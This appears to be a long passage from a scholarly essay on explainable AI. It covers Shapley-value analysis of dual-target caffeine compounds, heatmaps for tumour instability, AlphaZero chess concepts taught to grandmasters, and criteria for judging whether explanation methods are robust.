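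Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues trained deep networks to recognise the instability in ordinary stained slides (*Transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology*, 2023). Their system cuts each slide into small tiles, and a transformer (the type of network used in language models) combines information from all the tiles into one prediction. The study covered more than 13,000 patients in 16 groups. In a Yorkshire group not used in training, the system detected 99% of the unstable tumours. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports a pooled figure of 90% across 30 studies of the same task.

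Wagner and colleagues mapped how much each tile contributed to the prediction and whether it supported a prediction of instability. They showed three slides as examples. On the one from an unstable tumour, both maps highlighted a region rich in mucus, which pathologists already associated with instability. Heatmaps from individual parts of the transformer highlighted immune cells in the tumour, but also healthy muscle and blood vessels.

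Boge and Mosig accept that these heatmaps fit the known mechanism, but they point out that interpreting them depends almost entirely on background knowledge. Researchers need to know the mechanism to make sense of the heatmaps, so the match between the two cannot also test the mechanism. If the heatmaps had highlighted an unexpected region, researchers would have had a new prediction to test.

The heatmaps are better evidence about the network. If it had relied on differences between hospitals' scanners, there would be no particular reason for the maps to single out mucus. But heatmaps of this kind can miss relevant tissue. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* introduces HIPPO, a method that was more reliable than attention maps at finding the tissue that had caused a network to fail to detect a different mutation.

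Gustav and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for dual detection of microsatellite instability and POLE mutations*, found that a network trained to detect microsatellite instability can also identify tumours with mutations in POLE, a gene for an enzyme that copies DNA. These tumours also have very many mutations, but for a different reason. A network that responded only to something specific to failed repair should have missed them. The network probably responds at least in part to something the two kinds of tumour share, such as the immune reaction to large numbers of altered proteins. Confirming the role of the immune reaction would require showing that the network's output changes when the immune cells are absent from the image.

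### Calculating Shapley values

The third study, *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features* (Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath, 2021), examined compounds that act on both monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and the adenosine A2A receptor, which caffeine blocks. Drugs that act on both might help people with Parkinson's disease. The researchers used a public database to collect 52 compounds that act on both targets and 5,498 with a recorded effect on only one.

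Their model received each compound as a long list of yes-or-no entries, each recording whether the molecule contains a certain fragment, meaning an atom and its neighbours up to two bonds away. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The average of its accuracies on new dual-target and new single-target compounds was 0.95. A model trained on a different pair of targets scored 0.47 on the same task, no better than guessing, so the fragments that distinguish dual-target compounds must depend on the pair.

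Feldmann and colleagues used Shapley values to find these fragments. As with the panes of glass, each feature gets credit for its effect on the output, averaged over every order in which one could add the features. Here the calculation starts from the model's average output instead of a reference case:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain feature *i*. Here *n* is the total number of features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output given only the features in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

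Suppose a model has only two features, A and B, and an average output of 0.50. For a certain compound, the output is 0.70 if one knows only A, 0.60 if one knows only B, and 0.98 if one knows both.

| Order | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28 |
| B, then A | 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Shapley value | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The two values add up to 0.48, the difference between the prediction and the average output. On its own, A would add 0.20 and B would add 0.10. Together they add another 0.18, which the method divides equally between them. A Shapley value can also be negative, and a fragment's absence can receive credit as well as its presence.

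There are 2ⁿ possible sets of *n* features, so 50 features give about 10¹⁵. The dual-target compounds typically contained 47 fragments, and absent fragments also count as features. For decision trees, a faster algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values. When a tree splits on a feature outside the set, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training compounds went down each. For other models, including deep networks, researchers usually estimate the values. Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath (2020), in *Interpretation of machine learning models using shapley values*, compared the estimates with exact values for tree-based models and found a strong correlation.

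### The caffeine substructure

Feldmann and colleagues took the five fragments with the highest Shapley values in each dual-target compound the model had recognised. They kept the ten most frequent fragments and marked them on drawings of the molecules. In one compound, seven of the ten overlapped to form the outline of caffeine.

Of the 52 dual-target compounds, 27 contained a caffeine structure, compared with only 135 of the 5,498 single-target ones. One in six compounds with caffeine was therefore dual-target, compared with about one in 215 of the others. The model relied on caffeine so heavily that it classified nearly all of the 135 as dual-target, which was wrong according to the database. Some of these errors may be due to gaps in the data. For 17 of the 135, Feldmann and colleagues found published reports of an effect on the second target that was too weak to meet their threshold.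 Other compounds may never have been tested on both targets.

Caffeine is an inferred feature here because it is too large for any single fragment to cover. Shapley values measure each fragment's contribution separately, so people had to recognise the whole structure. The model does seem to depend on more than part of caffeine, since its central double ring also occurred, in other surroundings, in 16% of the single-target compounds that the model classified correctly.

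The resulting chemical hypothesis is that a caffeine structure helps to cause the double effect in a certain class of compounds. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found that Pretorius and colleagues had already made caffeine derivatives that act on both targets. Boge and Mosig regard this as independent confirmation because they consider those compounds clearly distinct from the ones in the study. They conclude that in this case, unlike in the other two, researchers used XAI to explain something in the world and also tested the explanation.

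### How strong the support for caffeine is

The laboratory work of Pretorius and colleagues dates from 2008, well before the machine-learning study. Old results can still test a hypothesis if nobody used them to form it. But a search for dual-target caffeine derivatives could hardly have refuted the hypothesis, because some of caffeine's many derivatives might act on both targets even if caffeine made no difference.

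Caffeine may also be common among the dual-target compounds partly because chemists looked for the double effect there. *Why Do We Need Multifunctional Neuroprotective and Neurorestorative Drugs*, a 2010 review, already described drugs with this double effect that researchers had developed from caffeine. According to *In silico studies of natural product-like caffeine derivatives*, several groups have used caffeine as a starting point for such drugs. Chemists who expect a double effect will test for both, and a compound can only enter the database as dual-target if someone has tested it on both targets.

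The effect would still be real. Wang, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesis and Evaluation of Phenylxanthine Derivatives as Potential Dual A2AR Antagonists/MAO-B Inhibitors*, made a series of compounds related to caffeine to test them on both targets. Several blocked the receptor strongly and inhibited the enzyme mildly. It remains uncertain how much more often compounds with a caffeine structure would have both effects if chemists tested all kinds of compounds equally.

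Boge and Mosig suggest an experiment that could settle this. Researchers would collect a large and varied group of compounds with the caffeine structure and another group without it, then compare how often compounds in each group have both effects. If they measured every compound on both targets, chemists' earlier choices of what to test would no longer matter. Researchers could also alter the caffeine part of a molecule and see whether the double effect disappears, although this may not always be chemically possible.

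The study also provides little evidence about deep networks, because its model was a random forest. *Explaining Multiclass Compound Activity Predictions Using Counterfactuals and Shapley Values*, a 2023 follow-up, also used random forests. This is not a problem for Boge and Mosig's general thesis, since one can estimate Shapley values for any model. But chemists can read the fragments that the random forest received, so they could recognise caffeine once they saw the important ones side by side. A high score for one pixel, or for one of 427 infrared measurements, would be much harder to interpret.

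### Testing what a deep network has found

Researchers have used deep networks to suggest features of diseased tissue to test in this way. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a 2026 review, describes a 2024 study of stomach cancer in which Zheng and colleagues generated altered images to find out which tissue features go with microsatellite instability. These features helped junior pathologists interpret slides, which is evidence that they are recognisable and useful but doesn't explain why they go with the instability. Researchers used HIPPO to form hypotheses about which melanoma patients might benefit from immunotherapy. Testing these hypotheses would require comparing their predictions with how patients respond to treatment.

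Schuhmacher and colleagues propose a more direct experiment for microsatellite instability. A network would mark the regions of a tumour that it associates with the instability, and researchers would then cut out these regions and compare their DNA with that of unmarked tumour from the same slice. If the marked regions contained more microsatellite errors, the network would have located the instability itself. If both contained the same number, the network would more likely be responding to something that accompanies the instability in only some parts of the tumour, such as mucus or immune cells.

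## Chess concepts learned by AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to find features that have no name and teach them to people. This is harder than finding features that experts already recognise, such as tumours or caffeine. The features came from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, and the students were four of the best players in the world.

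AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and select a move. Training starts from random weights. The program plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search selects and the results of the games. Training uses no human games, so any human chess concept found in the network's activations was not copied from people.

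### Probing for concepts that people already have

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts in the network. They treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple one is 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones score king safety or mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote 116 concepts themselves and took others from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose developers had spelled out how to evaluate a position.

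To find out whether a layer encodes a concept, they used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the layer's activations:

*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*

Here *z* is the list of 16,384 activations, and an algorithm adjusts *w* and *b* until *g*(*z*) predicts the concept's value as well as possible. The weights form a direction in activation space, much like a concept activation vector. The probe is simple on purpose, because a more powerful one might work out the concept for itself from the arrangement of the pieces. For concepts with a range of values, the score is

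*r*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the probe gives 25, the score is 0.75.

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept, at every layer and at many points in training, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For many concepts, the probes' scores stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. Scores also rose from layer to layer and usually levelled off after about the tenth of the 20 layers. Probes did much worse on the raw position or on an untrained network, so training must have made the concepts easier to read.

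A concept that a probe can read may still have no effect on the network's answers, like the diagonal in the glazier's network. So McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of the result from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the best weights settled close to the values beginners learn for the pieces. Material mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, had not yet seen the other results when he compared games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero and found a similar order.

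### What a probe cannot settle

In a preprint of the same study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe several limits of probing. No value of *r*² marks the point at which a network represents a concept. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75, which is high for something so complex but leaves room for differences. A probe that uses few activations can miss a concept spread over many, so a low score may be due to the probe rather than the network. A high score may come from something that is only correlated with the concept.

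The usual test is to change one concept and see how the network responds, but changing one chess concept can change others. Suppose a queen stands between an enemy rook and its own king. Moving the queen out of the rook's reach puts the king in check, so researchers can't change "the queen can be captured" on its own. They can change the network's activations directly instead, but this may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

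Probes also detect only the concepts that researchers have thought to test for. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's later layers either select moves or compute features outside the set of concepts tested. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers might contain features that people lack, or encode familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

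### Extracting concepts from lines of play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for unfamiliar chess concepts. They began with positions from AlphaZero's own games for which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with a worse line it had also examined, leaving out pairs that the search rated about equally.

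They then looked for a direction *v* such that

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻  for every move *t*

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are a layer's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and the worse line. If several directions satisfy this, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which usually means that it involves few hidden units. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

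Suppose a layer has two units. Over three moves, the preferred line gives activations of (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 2), and the worse line gives (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2). Suppose also that the two sides of the inequality must differ by at least 1, since otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy it. The direction (1, 0) gives differences of 1, 2 and 2. The direction (1, 0.5) also works, giving 1, 1 and 2, but its entries add up to 1.5 instead of 1. The method would therefore pick (1, 0), and the candidate concept is whatever the first unit measures.

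A direction found this way may not be the reason AlphaZero chose a line. Schut and colleagues note that many concepts could explain the same preference, and they reduce this ambiguity by comparing the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different moves.

### Selecting concepts that are teachable and new

Many candidate concepts applied only to the position they came from, so Schut and colleagues kept those that another network could learn. For each candidate, they collected more positions in which its direction separated the preferred line from a worse one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it to imitate the final version on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

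The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in the network's activations for human games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

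The novelty score measures how well a direction fits two collections of games, which is not quite the same as whether people know the concept. A grandmaster might know an idea that seldom comes up in human games. The score may also be biased towards accepting concepts, since the candidates came from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage, and be new only in the kind of position where it applies.

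### The study with grandmasters

All four grandmasters held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two received the same set. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the last phase, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described any of the concepts to them.

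| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(For the fourth player, Schut and colleagues list a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since they imply that the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. The gain would then be under three standard errors rather than about seven, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

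A larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. They acknowledge that the examples may have prompted the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to this. The puzzles in the last phase may also have been easier by chance, although a random split makes a large difference in difficulty less likely.

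In the experiment with the network, Schut and colleagues did include a suitable control, training some pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These pupils improved less than those trained on examples of a concept. But the pupils trained on a concept also improved more when tested on random positions, so the examples seem to be good chess lessons generally. This makes it harder to attribute the grandmasters' gains to particular concepts. A control group of grandmasters could have studied other instructive positions from AlphaZero's games before solving the same final puzzles.

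Scoring by AlphaZero's solution could also deny a grandmaster credit for a good move when AlphaZero prefers another that is equally good, though leaving out lines with similar ratings should have made this less common. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and examined its reply in a well-known opening where many people consider two replies equally good. Two of the networks strongly preferred one reply and two the other.

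### What the players took from the examples

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if Black had not advanced the pawn.

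In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. After seeing AlphaZero's continuation, the grandmaster could explain that the move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and would leave the queen better placed if the sacrifice came. The players could therefore give reasons for individual moves. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying the examples, and two of four new ones afterwards.

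It is much less clear what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. Much good chess fits that description, and they concede that exactly what the puzzles share isn't obvious. They also related the concept's direction to directions for known concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links roughly place the concept among familiar ideas but don't define it.

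### Using a feature without being able to state it

A definition may not be necessary on Páez's view, which is that people understand something to the extent that they can successfully use what they know about it. He draws on Henk de Regt, who thinks genuine understanding shows itself as a skill, and on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who equate understanding with the ability to say correctly what would happen if things were different. Ylikoski adds that we judge people's internal models by their performance. If the grandmasters' gains are real, a grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move in a new position has at least some understanding of the concept, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

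Others tie understanding more closely to knowledge. Peter Lipton holds that understanding why something happens is knowing its cause, and Kareem Khalifa that it is knowing an explanation. On either view, a player who finds the right move understands it only if they also know what makes it right. Sullivan has also argued against de Regt's claim about skill.

The evidence is incomplete even by the standard of successful use. Páez discusses an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues tested people's understanding of an automated adviser by asking them to identify the factor that had decided its advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Showing people the adviser's rules improved their answers to the first task but not the second, so someone can have one ability without the other. The grandmasters' scores measure only prediction. Páez also cites Buijsman's view that individual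 cases without a generalisation don't truly explain how an algorithm works. The puzzles are individual cases, and the players had to supply any generalisation themselves.

Suppose an apprentice glazier studies a dozen priced panes and can then price new ones correctly, but can't say how. He has learned something that tracks area, and he can predict the prices the glazier's network will output. But he could pass on his skill only by showing someone else more panes, and he couldn't ask why glass is sold by area, because he doesn't know that the price depends on area. He seems to have a practical understanding of the feature without an explanation of it. The same would hold for grandmasters who had learned AlphaZero's concepts. Their practical understanding would narrow the gap between discovery and understanding that Boge warns about, but wouldn't close it.

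Practical understanding also depends on people having a chance to use what they learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites evidence from Shin and colleagues that human Go players have improved since AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, by breaking away from traditional strategies. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) notes that AlphaFold's discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about proteins. Go and chess players can try out a new idea in their next game, whereas few people ever try to fold a protein themselves. Even in chess, the learner's skill matters. According to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), the lines that chess programs recommend are often too hard for most players to follow.

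A name would make it easier for players to discuss such a concept and ask why it works. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words for machine concepts, and Schut and colleagues agree that a truly new concept may require one. Chess is a good place to study why a concept works, because the rules determine which plans succeed, and anyone with a strong program can change one detail of a position and see whether the plan still works. By this test, the exposed king explains the queen sacrifice. A general explanation of the concept would have to cover all its examples.

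Before anyone coins a word for a concept, it would help to test whether the players have learned separate concepts. Researchers could mix new puzzles from several concepts and ask the players to sort them into groups. Players who had only become more willing to consider strange moves might solve more of the puzzles, but they couldn't tell which ones belonged together.

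## Schuster and Boge's criteria for trusting an explanation

When the grandmasters solved AlphaZero's puzzles, researchers could mark each solution by comparing it with AlphaZero's move. There is usually no known correct answer to compare an explanation of a network with. To check whether a heatmap highlights the pixels a network relied on, someone would already have to know which pixels those were, and then they wouldn't need the heatmap. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem and propose to reduce it by checking whether explanations are consistent with each other.

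Another substitute for a correct answer is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the network's confidence falls. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the result depends on the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether one tracks confidence in the network's answer or in the correct one. A grey patch may also lower confidence just because the network never saw grey patches in training. To remedy this, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe training a new network on the altered pictures in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. But as with data planing, the result then comes from a different network.

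Schuster and Boge take their approach from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses give the same result, the result is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

### The two criteria

Let *z* stand for a case, meaning an input together with the network's output, and let *A*(*z*) and *B*(*z*) be the explanations that methods A and B give for it. *Explanatory robustness* has two conditions:

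*d*(*A*(*z*₁), φ(*B*(*z*₁))) < ε

if *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) > γ, then *d*(*A*(*z*₁), φ(*B*(*z*₂))) > ε′

Here *d* is the distance between two explanations and *d*′ is the distance between two cases. The function φ converts B's output into a form comparable with A's, for instance by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The other Greek letters are tolerances, which researchers choose to suit the context. In words, different methods should explain the same case in nearly the same way, and should not agree when explaining very different cases.

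*Explanation method robustness* concerns a single method:

if *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) < α, then *d*(*A*(*z*₁), *A*(*z*₂)) < δ

if *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) > α′, then *d*(*A*(*z*₁), *A*(*z*₂)) > δ′

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases different ones. Since two different cases sometimes do have the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also offer a relaxed version of the last condition:

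P(*d*(*A*(*z*₁), *A*(*z*₂)) < Δ | *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) > α′) < λ

This allows very different cases to have matching explanations, as long as such matches are rare. Both criteria also have global versions, which compare whole models instead of cases.

Schuster and Boge want researchers to establish that each method is robust before comparing methods, because unreliable methods can agree by accident.

### Two methods and two loans

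Suppose a bank's network refuses one loan and grants another, and two methods rank five input features by importance, with 1 as the most important.

| | Refused: A | Refused: B | Granted: A | Granted: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Income | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Savings | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Age | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Years in job | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation for *n* features is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For the refused loan, *S* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If distance is 1 minus the correlation, the two methods' rankings are 0.1 apart for each loan. Between the two loans, A's rankings are 1.8 apart and B's are 1.7 apart. Comparing one method's ranking for the refused loan with the other's for the granted loan gives a distance of 1.9 or 1.5, depending on which method is used for which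 loan. If "similar" means below 0.5 and "different" means above 1, the example meets every condition except the one about similar cases, which would need a third applicant who closely resembles one of these two.

Now suppose both methods just rank the features in the order of the questions on the application form. They would agree perfectly about every applicant, and only the conditions on different cases would show that something was wrong.

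The result also depends on how one measures distance. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom considered the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. One of their measures is therefore the share of top features that two methods have in common. A stricter one also requires these features to have the same rank. For the top three features of the refused loan, the first measure is 1 and the stricter one is 1/3. Researchers should choose the measure and the tolerances before they see the results, because otherwise they could make almost any pair of explanations pass.

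### Trained and random networks

Schuster and Boge support their criteria with published failures. One comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. A random network has learned nothing, so its saliency maps should differ from the trained network's. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

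The results for the global condition on different models are more mixed than Schuster and Boge's conclusion that most saliency maps fail it. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change when all the weights were random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird in the picture was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the rank correlation between the signed scores had already dropped to about zero.

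Later studies have shown that the result of a randomisation test depends heavily on the similarity measure and the pictures used. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a classifier that produces its own importance map. After the weights were randomised, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which would suggest that the weights hardly mattered. Yet the overlap between the most important tenth of patches was 0.109, about what one would expect by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one common similarity score because Binder and colleagues found that such scores can stay deceptively high when structure from the input survives the randomisation. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified test in which each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. When a picture shows a single object,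 a map of its edges is probably hard to distinguish from a map of what determines the label.

The opposite failure would be different explanations for similar models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used 24 datasets to compare SHAP rankings for models that made identical predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Rankings agreed much more between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as a tree-based and a linear model. SHAP may not be at fault, because two models can make the same predictions on the available data and still compute different functions. A network using width and one using area would do this if every pane were four feet high. Whether those networks count as similar depends on whether the comparison includes panes of other heights.

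### Shifted inputs and matching maps

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks for recognising handwritten digits. The pixel values ran from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. The networks had the same weights, but the constants in the first layer differed so as to cancel the shift:

*b*₂ = *b*₁ − *w* · *m*

Here *m* is the amount added to the input. The two networks therefore gave the same answer for every digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation also gave the same maps for both networks, but gradient times input did not.

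The same thing would happen if the glazier recorded how far each side exceeds two feet. A 2-by-6-foot pane would be recorded as 0 and 4. With its constants adjusted, the network would still predict £17 and the gradient would still be 6 and 2, but gradient times input would change from 12 and 12 to 0 and 8.

Schuster and Boge count this as a failure to explain similar cases similarly, provided that *d*′ treats the original and shifted pictures as the same. With integrated gradients, the maps differ because a reference of zero means a black picture for one network and a white one for the other, so each map compares the digit with a different picture. Using a black picture as the reference for both networks made the maps match, but Kindermans and colleagues could still make them differ by adding a checkerboard pattern to every picture. Adding the same pattern to the reference would restore the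 match, but only someone who knew about the pattern could do that.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a single example of the opposite problem. For one picture of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Because both maps concern the same picture, the criterion would require them to be similar if *d*′ mainly compared pixels. Schuster and Boge avoid this by allowing *d*′ to compare inputs and outputs separately. They also need this for adversarial examples, where an almost unchanged picture gets a different label.

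Both of Rudin's maps could even be accurate, since the same part of the picture may matter for both labels.

### Disagreement between methods

Schuster and Boge cite *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) on disagreement between LIME and SHAP. Neely and colleagues applied LIME, integrated gradients, two versions of SHAP and a related method, DeepLIFT, to 500 texts from each of five datasets. They compared the methods' word rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged 0.27, so two methods put about 63% of pairs in the same order on average, when chance would give 50%. The average was 0.43 for an older type of language network and only 0.11 for a transformer.

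These averages exclude pairs of closely related methods, whose agreement is hardly independent evidence. For example, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, reached a τ of 0.97 on one dataset.

Explanation methods can agree. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs, where both methods scored whole regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. How the input is divided seems to strongly affect how much the methods agree.

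*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested this with a single feature, replacing exact ages with age bands while keeping the model the same. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its sampling noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. At most 5.8% of predicted classes changed, yet up to 94% of cases had a large change in the SHAP score without a change of class. LIME's rankings varied more between repeated runs than they did when ages were replaced with bands, so LIME was not necessarily more reliable. The order of the features mostly stayed the same, so comparing only the rankings would have missed most of the instability.

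Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use agreement to evaluate methods. A ranking captures only a small part of what a network does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For instance, if two words contradict each other, it is unclear which is more important. A correct explanation could also fail explanatory robustness because the method it is compared with is bad.

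### Explaining the same thing

Schuster and Boge's best reply to the argument about equally faithful rankings is their condition that any methods being compared must have the same explanatory goal. Their example is a global SHAP explanation and a local LIME explanation, which nobody should expect to match. But even two local explanations of one prediction can explain different things. For the 2-by-6-foot pane, the gradient ranks width first (6 for width, 2 for height), while Shapley values with a 2-by-2-foot reference rank height first (0 for width, 8 for height). Both rankings are right, because making the pane slightly wider would raise the price faster than making it slightly taller, but only its height explains why it costs £17 and the reference pane £9.

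One method may also explain the model while another partly explains the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of Shapley value, both of which require the model's average output when only some features are known. The *interventional* kind fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the *observational* kind uses values that tend to occur with the known ones.

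Suppose a network predicts a pane's price as £2 per foot of width, regardless of height, and every pane in the data is twice as high as it is wide. The average pane is 3 feet wide and 6 feet high, so the predicted price of a pane 5 feet wide and 10 feet high is £4 above that of the average pane. Interventional Shapley values attribute all £4 to width and nothing to height. Observational Shapley values attribute £2 to each, because a pane's height determines its width in this data.

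Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, yet observational Shapley values gave it some credit, while interventional ones gave it none.

Each kind was better for a different purpose. When Chen and colleagues changed loan applicants' features in order of importance, following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational ranking found more of the 40. A researcher who treated both as "the SHAP explanation" would see a failure of explanatory robustness, although each correctly explains something.

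Confusing a pattern in a model's predictions with the features the model uses can have serious consequences. COMPAS is a commercial model that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model could describe a real pattern in the predictions without showing which features COMPAS uses.

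Two other papers set similar conditions. *GRANITE* (2026) counts a difference as disagreement only if both explanations concern the same behaviour and the same type of influence. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that disagreement is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods share their references, perturbations and other mathematical choices. This makes comparisons cleaner but conflicts with the reason for using several methods, because methods that share all these choices will tend to agree whether or not they are right, as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP did. Ideally, the methods would have the same explanandum but differ in how they explain it.

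### Applying the criteria to inferred features

Schuster and Boge define their criteria for explanations of predictions and whole models. They add in passing that methods could also target "whatever other feature or property we might be interested in", which could include inferred features. But *d* would then have to measure whether two methods have found the same feature.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine between two directions in activation space. In one of the tests that Korznikov and colleagues ran on artificial activations, an autoencoder matched only 3 of the 3,200 correct directions with a cosine above 0.8. But the cosine can be meaningless when the directions come from different networks. If a second glazier's network had units A and B swapped, it would still price by area, but its direction for area would have a cosine of −1 with the first network's.

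One could instead compare the values of the two features over many inputs. This works for any pair of networks, but the result depends on which inputs are used. If all the panes had the same height, for example, width and area would look like the same feature.

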